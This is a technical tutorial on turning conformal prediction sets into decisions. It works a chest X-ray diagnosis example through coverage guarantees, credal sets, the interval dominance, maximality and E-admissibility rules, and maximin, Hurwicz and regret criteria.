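# How to choose an action from a prediction set

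## What does a prediction set tell someone who has to act?

A prediction set is a list of outcomes for one case that should contain the true outcome. A program that reads chest X-rays might return "pneumonia or COVID-19" where an ordinary classifier would return "pneumonia". A model that predicts a quantity might return a range, such as a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. The set usually comes with a stated coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true outcome. Statisticians write coverage as 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate, so α = 0.1 means 90% coverage.

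Many prediction sets come from conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s. It works with any model and assumes very little about the data, but it does not supply a decision. A doctor who reads "pneumonia or COVID-19" still has to choose between antibiotics, isolation and another test, and the set contains no probabilities to help weigh those options. Two areas of research are relevant to this choice. The theory of imprecise probability studies how to make decisions using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Recent research on conformal prediction develops ways to construct prediction sets, or choose actions directly, for a particular loss function.

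### The decision problem

The agent sees the features x of a case (here, the X-ray image) and must pick an action a before anyone knows the outcome y. The loss ℓ(a, y) measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y. If the agent knew the probability of each outcome given the image, the standard advice would be to take the action with the lowest expected loss. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) starts from the case where the agent doesn't have these probabilities, and its only reliable information about y is a set with a coverage guarantee. A policy is then a rule that assigns an action to every possible set. With four possible diagnoses there are 15 non-empty sets, so the policy would fit in a table of 15 rows.

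In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on a public database of chest X-rays labelled with four diagnoses: Normal, Pneumonia, COVID-19 and Lung Opacity. They gave the decision maker four actions. The losses below are 10 minus the utilities in their table, which range from 0 to 10.

| Action | Loss if Normal | Loss if Pneumonia | Loss if Lung Opacity | Loss if COVID-19 |
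|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Further testing | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Each action is exactly right for one diagnosis. Doing nothing is perfect for a healthy patient and close to the worst choice for anyone else, while the loss from further testing is never more than 6. This table has no clinical standing, because Kiyani and colleagues produced its numbers with ChatGPT as a proof of concept and say that real use would need a more principled one. The numbers are adequate for comparing decision rules, since the rules work with whatever table they are given.

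### How split conformal prediction builds the set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the data between training the model and calibrating the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this recipe for a classifier that outputs a probability for each label:

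1. Train the model, and keep back n labelled cases that it never sees in training.
2. Score each held-out case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every label whose own score is at most q, which is every label with a model probability of at least 1 − q.

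Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hospital holds back 19 X-rays and wants 90% coverage. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, q is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, which is 0.78, and a diagnosis enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.22. For a new patient, the model gives Pneumonia 0.55, COVID-19 0.30, Lung Opacity 0.11 and Normal 0.04, so the set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}.

If the hospital asks for 95% instead, q moves to the 19th score, the bar drops to 0.07, and Lung Opacity joins the set. At 99%, the formula requires a 20th score, which does not exist. The method then treats q as infinite and returns all four diagnoses, because 19 cases are too few to support a 99% claim for any smaller set.

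The "n + 1" in the recipe is the correction that makes the guarantee exact, and the reason for it is short. Assume exchangeability, meaning that the 19 held-out cases and the new one could swap places in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The new patient also has a score, although nobody can compute it until the true diagnosis is known. By exchangeability that score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks among the 20 scores (leaving ties aside). The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the rank is 18 or lower, and the chance of that is 18/20. In general

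P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set for a random new case. Without ties the probability is also no higher than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The coverage guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the sets have to be larger, and if the scores are pure noise, the sets are random selections of labels. The guarantee does require the new case to resemble the held-out ones. A new scanner or an epidemic that changes the mix of patients can break this exchangeability. Misusing the held-out data can also void the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) includes an exercise on why the guarantee no longer holds when someone picks the better of two models by their error on the same cases later used to calibrate the sets.

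The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. A hospital calibrates only once, so its own coverage may be higher or lower. For independent cases and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the long-run coverage after one calibration follows a Beta distribution. With 19 held-out cases, that distribution has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, which leaves a risk of about 8% that the hospital's true coverage is below 80%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to just under one point.

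### Coverage on average and coverage for this patient

The guarantee above is also an average over patients, called marginal coverage, and more calibration data does not change that. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives every patient a range with 95% coverage. The ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is above 95%. This is possible if under-25s make up no more than 5% of the clinic's patients. In the X-ray example, if one patient in ten has COVID-19, a 90% method could leave COVID-19 out of the set for all of them and still keep its guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score used above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones.

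What the patient would like is conditional coverage, which holds within a stated class of cases. In its strictest form the class is a single value of the features:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every image from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. The result applies when the features vary continuously, so that no exact image ever recurs. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a textbook proof. Suppose a method has 90% coverage at every image, whatever the population. Pick any image x and any diagnosis, say Normal. Now alter the population slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε a patient has exactly the image x and the diagnosis Normal. In the altered population everyone with image x is Normal, so the method must include Normal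 at x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n cases from the altered population differs from an ordinary sample with probability at most nε, so in the original population the method must include Normal at x with probability at least 0.9 − nε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, that probability must be at least 0.9, and the same holds for every other diagnosis.

The same goes for every diagnosis and every image. With four diagnoses, the average set therefore has at least 3.6 members, which is no better than returning the full list nine times in ten and an empty list otherwise. The bound applies to ordinary populations as well as strange ones, so a method can't give sharp sets for ordinary populations and useless sets only for strange ones.

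Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that one can do essentially no better than to demand 99.5% coverage overall, which makes the sets very wide. One can instead guarantee coverage within a limited number of groups by naming them in advance and computing a separate q for each. The groups can be age bands or the diagnoses themselves, and grouping by diagnosis would rule out the case where the sets miss every COVID-19 patient. Each group needs roughly 1/α held-out cases of its own, about ten at 90% coverage, or its sets become uninformative. Coverage among patients who have COVID-19 is still not what the doctor needs when choosing a treatment, because the doctor knows the image and the set but not the diagnosis. Guaranteeing coverage among the patients who receive a given treatment requires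 other methods.

### Two ways to read a set as probabilities

The theory of imprecise probability works on credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, each of which the agent treats as possible. To use the theory, the agent must first turn the prediction set S into a credal set, and there are two natural ways to do so.

- **The confined reading** admits every distribution that puts all its probability on S. For {Pneumonia, COVID-19} that means any split between the two diagnoses, from all pneumonia to all COVID-19.
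- **The coverage reading** admits every distribution Q with Q(S) ≥ 1 − α. At 90% coverage, up to a tenth of the probability may then lie on Normal and Lung Opacity, in any proportion.

The coverage reading allows every distribution that the confined reading does, plus those that put up to α of the probability outside the set, so the two coincide when α is zero. Suppose the set is {Normal} and the choice is to do nothing. Under the confined reading the expected loss is 0, because the patient is certainly healthy. Under the coverage reading it can be as high as 1, because a tenth of the probability might lie on pneumonia, at a loss of 10. The difference is small in this table, but if untreated pneumonia had a loss of 1,000, the expected loss could reach 100, and doing nothing would no longer look safe. Wang and Dobriban adopt the coverage reading for this reason, and derive from it a formula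 for the worst-case expected loss of any action.

The coverage reading also has a weakness, because Q(S) ≥ 1 − α for this patient is a claim of conditional coverage, and conformal prediction provides only marginal coverage. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this gap. They derive their rule for an idealised set with conditional coverage, then apply it to ordinary conformal sets and rely on experiments to show that it still helps.

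If the hospital had chosen 85% coverage for its 19 X-rays, q would be the 17th score, 0.66, the bar for including a label would be 0.34, and the same patient's set would be {Pneumonia} alone. Under the coverage reading, this patient has pneumonia with a probability of at least 85%, but the model gave it 55%. If the model is right about this image, the coverage reading is false for this patient. The 85% guarantee still holds, because higher coverage on easier images makes up the difference. The confined reading is even further off, at 100%. Neither reading follows from marginal coverage for a single case. An agent who uses one of them needs another justification, such as evidence that coverage is fairly even across patients, or a goal that is itself an average over cases, as Kiyani and colleagues use.

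### Which member is likelier, and how bad a miss would be

Suppose two patients get the set {Pneumonia, COVID-19}. For the first, the true odds are nine to one in favour of pneumonia, so the expected loss is 0.7 for antibiotics, 2.9 for further testing and 6.3 for quarantine. For the second, the odds are nine to one in favour of COVID-19, and the expected loss is 0.7 for quarantine, 2.1 for testing and 6.3 for antibiotics. The best action for one patient is the worst of these three for the other, but an agent who sees only the set has to choose the same action for both.

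The calibration scores retain some of the lost information. For each diagnosis, one can compute the share of the 20 scores, its own included, that are at least as high as its own. For the patient in the example, the shares are 0.30 for Pneumonia, 0.15 for COVID-19, 0.10 for Lung Opacity and 0.05 for Normal. The conformal set at any level contains the diagnoses whose share exceeds α. Cella and Martin, in *Validity, consonant plausibility measures, and conformal prediction* (2020), call such a function a plausibility contour and consider the set's coverage only a weak form of validity. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) use the same function in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*. If its highest value is below 1, one can raise that value to 1. The highest value within any group of diagnoses is then an upper limit on that group's probability, and the distributions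 that respect all the limits form a credal set. They prove that the set of outcomes that contains the correct one with probability 1 − α under this credal set is exactly the conformal set. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) builds on the same construction, in which the scores rank the labels and so define a series of nested sets.

This richer credal set separates pneumonia from COVID-19, which the plain set cannot do, but it has the same problem with single cases. In the example, it caps the combined probability of all other diagnoses at 15%, so pneumonia again gets at least 85%, compared with the model's 55%. The order of the diagnoses comes from the model, and the limits are only as reliable for one patient as the marginal guarantee they are based on.

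Even the scores don't show how severe a miss would be, because that depends on the loss table, which the recipe doesn't use. The sets {Normal} and {Lung Opacity} each have one member, and each points to an action with no loss if the set is right, which is doing nothing for {Normal} and further testing for {Lung Opacity}. If the set is wrong, doing nothing can lead to a loss of 10, while testing leads to a loss of at most 6. Coverage counts either error as one miss. Two hospitals could therefore both report 90% coverage even if the misses at one are sick patients whom doctors send home and the misses at the other are healthy people who get a needless test.

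## Which actions does a prediction set rule out?

An agent who has a prediction set and a loss table can reject some actions without knowing how likely each member of the set is. Suppose the set is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}. Doing nothing has a loss of 10 under either diagnosis, while further testing has a loss of 3 or 2, so doing nothing is worse regardless of how likely each diagnosis is. But antibiotics have no loss if the patient has pneumonia and a loss of 7 if the patient has COVID-19, so whether they are better than testing depends on the probabilities.

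Researchers in imprecise probability use three main rules to eliminate actions in this way: interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility. Each rule returns the actions that remain, but the rules have different criteria for removing an action.

### The three rules

Under the confined reading of a prediction set S, the credal set M contains every distribution that puts all its probability on S. Let L(a, Q) be the expected loss of action a under a distribution Q, and let low(a) and high(a) be the lowest and highest values of L(a, Q) over all Q in M.

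- Interval dominance discards a if some rival b has high(b) < low(a). The rival at its worst is then still better than a at its best.
- Maximality discards a if some rival b has L(b, Q) < L(a, Q) for every Q in M. The same rival has to win under every distribution.
- E-admissibility keeps a only if at least one Q in M satisfies L(a, Q) ≤ L(b, Q) for every action b. An action can fail this test even if no single rival always beats it, because one rival may win under some distributions and another under the rest.

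If M contains a single distribution, all three rules reduce to choosing the lowest expected loss.

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) also credits the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about the idea in 1952. Peter Walley adopted maximality in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999) traces the word "maximal" to Amartya Sen's work on social choice. For interval dominance, Troffaes cites a paper by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini on diagnosing dementia from incomplete cognitive data.

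### Why the three lists are nested

Every E-admissible action is maximal, and every maximal action survives interval dominance. Troffaes proves both steps, and the argument is short.

If a is E-admissible, it has the lowest expected loss under some distribution Q* in M. No other action can have lower expected loss than a under every distribution in M, because none does under Q*. So a is maximal.

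Now suppose interval dominance discards a because of a rival b. For every Q in M,

L(b, Q) ≤ high(b) < low(a) ≤ L(a, Q).

So b beats a under every distribution, and a is not maximal. It follows that a maximal action always survives interval dominance.

If there are finitely many actions, no list can be empty, because every distribution in M has at least one action with the lowest expected loss. The lists can all differ for the same problem. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%, interval dominance keeps five bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three.

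### How to compute each list

Under the confined reading, an action's expected loss is a weighted average of its losses over the diagnoses in S. So low(a) and high(a) are the smallest and largest of action a's losses over those diagnoses, and both can be read from the loss table. Interval dominance rules out every action whose low value exceeds the smallest high value among all the actions. Maximality rules out action a if some action b has a lower expected loss under every distribution, which happens exactly when b has a strictly lower loss than a for every diagnosis in S.

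E-admissibility requires a search, because the distribution that favours an action may lie anywhere in M. For each action a, a computer looks for probabilities Q(y) on the members of S that satisfy

Q(y) ≥ 0, Σ Q(y) = 1, and Σ Q(y)[ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(b, y)] ≤ 0 for every rival b.

This search is a linear program, and the action is E-admissible if a solution exists. With two diagnoses in the set, one number describes Q, so the search is easy by hand.

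For more complicated credal sets, low(a) and high(a) also need linear programs. With n actions, Troffaes counts 2n bounds for interval dominance, n² − n pairwise comparisons for maximality, and n linear programs for E-admissibility, each with n additional constraints. *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) reduces the count for interval dominance to 2n − 1, because the action with the smallest high value always survives. For 50 actions, that means 99 linear programs for interval dominance and 2,450 for maximality. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first even if one prefers a stricter rule, since the stricter rule would also discard any action that interval dominance discards.

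Some applications use only interval dominance. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a language model with several adapters, which are small trained add-ons that each give their own probability for every candidate answer. The smallest and largest probabilities for an answer are its bounds. If interval dominance leaves one answer, the model gives it, and otherwise it presents all the remaining answers. Interval dominance needs only the bounds on each answer, whereas maximality and E-admissibility need the full credal set. It is less suitable for decisions in several stages, such as a test followed by a treatment. Troffaes notes that it does not work with dynamic programming, which saves a great deal of computation by solving such problems backwards from the last stage.

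### Three sets from the X-ray example

The table shows which actions each rule keeps for three of the possible prediction sets.

| Prediction set | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Pneumonia, COVID-19} | Antibiotics, quarantine, testing | Antibiotics, quarantine, testing | Antibiotics, quarantine, testing |
| {Normal, Lung Opacity} | All four | No action, testing | No action, testing |
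| {Normal, Pneumonia} | No action, antibiotics, testing | No action, antibiotics, testing | No action, antibiotics |

For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, let p be the probability of pneumonia. The expected loss is 10 for no action, 7(1 − p) for antibiotics, 7p for quarantine and 2 + p for testing. Quarantine is best if p is below 1/3, testing is best between 1/3 and 5/8, and antibiotics are best above 5/8, so all three are E-admissible. Testing never has an expected loss above 3, so even interval dominance rules out taking no action. To choose among the other three, the doctor only needs to judge which of the three ranges p falls in.

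For the set {Normal, Lung Opacity}, testing has a loss of 6 if the diagnosis is Normal and 0 if it is Lung Opacity. Antibiotics and quarantine each have a loss of 8 under Normal and 6 under Lung Opacity. Testing is better under both diagnoses, so maximality rules out antibiotics and quarantine. Testing and no action remain, and no action is better if the probability of Normal exceeds 0.6.

Interval dominance keeps all four actions for this set. The lowest possible expected loss of antibiotics is 6, which occurs if the patient certainly has lung opacity. The highest possible expected loss of testing is also 6, which occurs if the patient is certainly healthy. Testing's highest loss is not below antibiotics' lowest, so antibiotics stay, and so does quarantine. The two losses can never apply to the same patient, which is why interval dominance can keep an action even when another is better in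 every case. Troffaes avoids the problem here by first removing any action if another is at least as good under every outcome and better under at least one. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls this the non-domination principle. Nakharutai and colleagues define interval dominance without that first step, so their version keeps antibiotics and quarantine.

For {Normal, Pneumonia}, let r be the probability that the patient is healthy. The expected loss is 10(1 − r) for no action, 8r for antibiotics, 7 + r for quarantine and 3 + 3r for testing. The expected loss is at least 7 for quarantine and at most 6 for testing, so all three rules discard quarantine. Testing has a lower expected loss than antibiotics when r is above 0.6, and a lower expected loss than no action when r is below 7/13, or about 0.54. No single action is better than testing at every value of r, so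 testing is maximal. But the two ranges do not overlap, so at least one of antibiotics and no action is better than testing at every value of r, and testing is not E-admissible.

Testing narrowly fails to be E-admissible. It comes closest at r = 5/9, where its expected loss is 4.67 and that of both no action and antibiotics is 4.44. If testing a healthy patient had a loss of 5.6 instead of 6, testing would tie for best at that point and become E-admissible, so the result depends on the exact losses in the table. ChatGPT originally produced them, but Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, use the same table and report that a respiratory-medicine clinician specified and confirmed its entries. One clinician's approval of round numbers doesn't establish that the loss for testing a healthy patient is 6 rather than 5.6.

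Wang and Dobriban also tried a version of the table that multiplies the losses for a sick patient by ten if the doctor does nothing or treats the wrong disease. With those losses, testing is the best action for {Normal, Pneumonia} whenever r is between 0.6 and about 0.94. The tie for {Normal, Lung Opacity} also disappears, because the lowest loss of antibiotics and quarantine rises to 8, and interval dominance then discards both.

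### Allowing for a miss

Under the coverage reading, up to α of the probability may lie outside the prediction set, and some eliminations hold for larger α than others. For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, the loss from taking no action is at least 7 higher than the loss from testing inside the set. Outside it, the most favourable case for taking no action is a healthy patient, for whom its loss is 6 lower. Testing therefore has the lower expected loss under every distribution with at most α outside the set if 7(1 − α) − 6α is positive, which means α below 7/13. By the same calculation, testing is better than antibiotics for {Normal, Lung Opacity} up to α = 0.4, and better than quarantine up to α = 0.5. A 90% set has α = 0.1, well below all three limits.

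The case against testing is much weaker when the prediction set is {Normal, Pneumonia}. Suppose the probabilities are 0.52 for Normal, 0.38 for Pneumonia and 0.10 for Lung Opacity, which a 90% set allows. Testing then has an expected loss of 4.26, against 4.70 for no action and 4.76 for antibiotics, so it is E-admissible. A probability of just over 3% on Lung Opacity is enough to make testing E-admissible, so an agent who rules it out is relying on the confined reading.

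### Should an agent drop an action that is never best?

Even if the set {Normal, Pneumonia} is certain to contain the diagnosis, maximality still allows testing and E-admissibility rules it out. Levi argues for ruling it out. Even an agent who believes there is one correct probability, but doesn't know it, can see that testing is not the best action at that probability, whatever it is. Levi argues that nobody should choose an option that is not optimal under any distribution they still consider possible, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

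Levi also objects that maximality discards relevant information about the size of the losses. In one example, an agent can bet on either of two outcomes or decline to bet. If a correct bet wins $55 and a wrong one loses $45, declining is never best. If the amounts are swapped, declining is sometimes best. Maximality permits declining in both cases because it compares options only two at a time.

The X-ray table contains a similar pair. For both {Normal, Pneumonia} and {Normal, COVID-19}, testing is the second-best action under each diagnosis, and maximality keeps it. But testing a COVID-19 patient has a loss of 2, compared with 3 for a pneumonia patient. This lower loss makes testing the best action for {Normal, COVID-19} when the probability of Normal is between 1/2 and 4/7.

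Oddly, E-admissibility can rule out an action that no single alternative rules out. Suppose the doctor facing {Normal, Pneumonia} can choose only between testing and no action, or only between testing and antibiotics. In either case, both options are E-admissible. When all three are available, testing is no longer E-admissible. Levi accepts this as a result of having no definite probabilities by which to rank the options.

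There is also a practical reason not to rule out testing. Its loss never exceeds 6, while antibiotics can lead to a loss of 8 and no action to a loss of 10. An agent who uses the maximin rule to limit the worst outcome would therefore choose testing, even though E-admissibility forbids it. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) offers an intermediate criterion that lets the agent decide how far a maximal action may depart from E-admissibility.

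### A lottery that beats testing

The disagreement goes away if the agent can choose at random. Suppose the doctor does nothing with probability 0.27 and prescribes antibiotics with probability 0.73. For a healthy patient, the expected loss is 0.73 × 8 = 5.84, compared with 6 for testing. For a patient with pneumonia, it is 0.27 × 10 = 2.7, compared with 3 for testing. Randomizing this way has a lower expected loss than testing under both diagnoses, so testing is no longer maximal. Any probability of doing nothing between 0.25 and 0.30 also rules out testing.

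Such a lottery always exists when the credal set includes its boundary, as it does on the confined reading. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003) that, under this condition, for any action that is not E-admissible, some mixture of E-admissible actions does better under every distribution in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore rule out the same actions when every lottery over the actions is itself an option, as Walley had already shown.

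Levi doubts that agents usually have all these lotteries available, and medicine shows why they might not. Among 100 pneumonia patients, testing everyone would give each patient a loss of 3, for a total of 300. The lottery would reduce the total expected loss to 270, but it would leave about 27 patients untreated, each with a loss of 10. A hospital that cares only about the total should prefer the lottery, but a doctor who has to justify each patient's treatment could reasonably refuse it. For such a doctor the lottery is not a real option, so it is a weak argument against testing.

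### What a list of actions is good for

If the prediction set contains the true diagnosis, the best action for that diagnosis is E-admissible, because M includes the distribution that puts all its probability on that diagnosis. By the nesting result, the other two rules also keep this action. Marginal coverage is therefore enough to guarantee that, with a 90% set, the list includes the best action for the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average, whichever rule the doctor uses. As with coverage itself, the list may omit this action more often for some kinds of patient than for others.

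The number of actions left depends on the loss table. In the X-ray example, every diagnosis has a different best action, so a set with two diagnoses leaves at least two actions, and a set with all four rules out none. With other loss tables, a set with several diagnoses can leave only one action. Li and Yu describe a case in which the prediction set for a skin lesion contains melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, both skin cancers. In their loss table, an urgent specialist referral has a loss of 0 for both, and every other action has a loss of at least 1. All three rules leave only the urgent referral, so the doctor can refer the patient before knowing which cancer it is.

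Another advantage is that better information, in the form of a smaller credal set, never lengthens the list under any of the three rules (Troffaes). A doctor who gets a long list can therefore tell that the evidence is not yet enough to decide between the actions. Rules that always return one action hide this, because they usually pick one even under complete ignorance.

Even when several actions remain, the doctor has to choose one. Levi holds that choosing an E-admissible action does not commit the agent to calling it optimal. The agent may apply a second criterion to the remaining actions, as Levi's own theory does, for instance by looking at how bad each could turn out to be. Some calculations require that second criterion. To decide whether another scan is worth its cost, a hospital would compare the expected loss with and without it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*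 (2026) notes that a rule that returns several actions gives no single figure for this comparison until someone adds a way of selecting among them.

Choosing freely among E-admissible actions can also go wrong when decisions are linked. Suppose two members of a household are known to have the same illness, and the prediction set for each is {Pneumonia, COVID-19}. A doctor could give antibiotics to one and quarantine the other, since both actions are E-admissible, but the total loss would be 7 whichever illness they have. Testing both would give a lower total loss in either case, 6 for pneumonia and 4 for COVID-19.

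Adam Elga uses problems like this, in which an agent makes a series of choices, to argue against imprecise probabilities in general. Chandler replies that Elga's principle for such choices is too strong, and that at least one version of the imprecise approach, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker principle. In the household example, the doctor can avoid the mistake by applying the rules to both treatments as a single plan. Giving one patient antibiotics and quarantining the other has a fixed loss of 7, while testing both has a loss of at most 6, so even interval dominance discards the first plan.

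## How should one action be chosen from those that remain?

For the set {Normal, Pneumonia}, E-admissibility leaves the doctor two actions, doing nothing and giving antibiotics, and maximality also leaves further testing. The doctor still has to pick one. Several older rules assign each action a single number, and the doctor takes the action with the lowest number. Under maximin, the best known of these rules, the doctor chooses testing, which E-admissibility rules out.

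### Five ways to score an action

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed scoring an action by its worst outcome. For a prediction set S, the maximin rule chooses the action a that minimises

max over y in S of ℓ(a, y).

The name "maximin" comes from utilities, where the agent maximises the minimum. Authors who work with losses often call the rule minimax. The rule is attractive because it guarantees that, if S contains the true diagnosis, the loss cannot exceed the chosen action's score, whatever the probabilities within S, and no other single action has a lower limit.

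Γ-maximin extends this to a credal set M. It scores an action by high(a), its worst expected loss over the distributions in M. Troffaes compares the choice to a game in which nature picks the distribution that hurts the agent most. Nakharutai and colleagues note that finding the Γ-maximin action takes one linear program per action.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it applied Γ-maximin to some set of distributions. Epstein and Schneider (2002) restate these axioms in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. The agent must be able to rank all options, and it must rank a mixture of two equally good options at least as high as either one. Mixing two options with the same lottery must not change their ranking if the lottery's odds are known. Expected utility theory requires this last property, called independence, for mixtures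 with any third option.

Under the confined reading, maximin and Γ-maximin agree, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst diagnosis. They can differ when the doctor knows more, for example that the probability of Normal in {Normal, Pneumonia} lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The worst expected loss is then 8 for no action, 4 for antibiotics, 7.5 for quarantine and 4.5 for testing, so Γ-maximin picks antibiotics, while maximin still picks testing.

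The best-case rule scores an action by its smallest loss in S. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the worst case:

w × (worst loss) + (1 − w) × (best loss).

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each action with the best action in hindsight. The regret of a under y is ℓ(a, y) minus the smallest loss of any available action under y. The rule picks the action whose greatest regret is smallest.

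For {Normal, Pneumonia}, the scores are as follows.

| Action | Worst loss | Best loss | Hurwicz score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 10w | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 8w | 8 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 7 + w | 8 |
| Further testing | 6 | 3 | 3 + 3w | 6 |

Maximin picks testing here, as it does with this loss table for all 11 sets that contain more than one diagnosis. The best-case rule leaves a tie between doing nothing and antibiotics. It leaves a tie for each of those 11 sets, because every diagnosis in the set has its own action with no loss.

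### What the Hurwicz weight means

Hurwicz's rule picks antibiotics if 8w is less than 3 + 3w, which means w below 0.6, and testing if w is higher. (At w = 0 it becomes the best-case rule, and antibiotics tie with doing nothing.)

The rule applies the weight to a different diagnosis for each action, so the weight is not a probability even though it looks like one. The worst case for antibiotics is a healthy patient, and the worst case for doing nothing is a patient with pneumonia. With w = 0.8, the rule scores antibiotics as if the patient were 80% likely to be healthy, and scores doing nothing as if the same patient were 80% likely to have pneumonia. The rule can therefore choose testing even though testing is not the best action under any single distribution.

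A doctor can't determine w from an X-ray. Two doctors with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 would treat the same patient differently, and neither would have evidence that the other was wrong. Even once w is chosen, it doesn't always determine the action. For {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, antibiotics and quarantine both score 7w and testing scores 2 + w, so for any weight below 1/3, antibiotics and quarantine tie for best, even though they are meant for different diseases.

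Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz gave an argument from axioms for Hurwicz's rule, which Denœux sets out for an agent who knows nothing about the probabilities. Under these axioms, the choice should not change if the agent removes options it would not have chosen, relabels the actions and outcomes, or splits one outcome into two with identical losses. The choice should also respect dominance. Together with some regularity assumptions, these conditions imply that only the best and worst outcomes of each action matter.

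The condition about splitting outcomes rules out treating all members of the set as equally likely. With equal probabilities on Normal and Pneumonia, antibiotics have the lowest expected loss, at 4. If the hospital's software listed healthy men and healthy women as separate outcomes, equal probabilities would give a 2/3 chance that the patient is healthy, and doing nothing would have the lowest expected loss, at 3.33. The choice of treatment shouldn't depend on how a programmer divided the labels. But a rule that uses only an action's smallest and largest losses may ignore eight of the ten losses when the set has ten diagnoses.

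### Harm that no action can prevent

Minimax regret agrees with maximin here only because every diagnosis in the table has an action with zero loss, which makes regret equal to loss. Suppose a more dangerous strain of pneumonia adds 6 to the loss of every action for a pneumonia patient. Testing then has a worst loss of 9, while the worst loss for antibiotics is still 8, which occurs when the patient is healthy. Maximin now selects antibiotics instead of testing, although the new strain has not changed the difference in loss between any two actions. Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable 6 and still selects testing. An agent who minimises expected loss would not change its choice either, whatever probabilities it used.

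A different weakness of regret is that it depends on which actions are available. If hospital policy forbids sending these patients home, testing becomes the best available action for a healthy patient. With the original losses, the greatest regret is then 2 for antibiotics and 3 for testing, so the rule picks antibiotics. If the hospital lifts the ban, the rule switches to testing, even though it still sends nobody home untreated. Denœux shows the same kind of reversal with stocks and considers it a good reason to reject minimax regret. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a choice meant to be robust to unknown probabilities properly depends on context, and so may violate the usual consistency conditions. The X-ray case gives that defence some support, because needless antibiotics are a bigger mistake when the doctor could have sent the patient home than when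 the only alternatives were nearly as bad.

### Choosing an action that is never best

By picking testing, the maximin rule conflicts with E-admissibility. Troffaes proves that a Γ-maximin choice is always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible.

The best-case rule always chooses an action that passes Levi's test. Suppose action a has the lowest best-case expected loss of all the actions, and reaches it under the distribution Q*. No other action can have a lower expected loss under Q*, because no other action has a lower expected loss even in its own best case. Passing the test is therefore a weak recommendation by itself, since a rule that ignores every danger always passes and a cautious rule can fail.

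Levi's approach avoids the conflict by first keeping only the E-admissible actions and then choosing the one with the smallest worst loss. For {Normal, Pneumonia}, it selects antibiotics, which have a worst loss of 8, over doing nothing, which has a worst loss of 10. Antibiotics are best under some distribution, but their worst loss is 2 points higher than that of the maximin action. This two-stage rule agrees with maximin on the other 14 sets, because testing is E-admissible for every one of them that contains more than one diagnosis.

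A doctor who knew the odds would never test, because another action is always better. But testing falls short of the best action by at most 6, when the patient is certainly healthy, while antibiotics can fall short by as much as 8 and doing nothing by as much as 10. A doctor with no idea of the odds therefore has a sensible reason to test.

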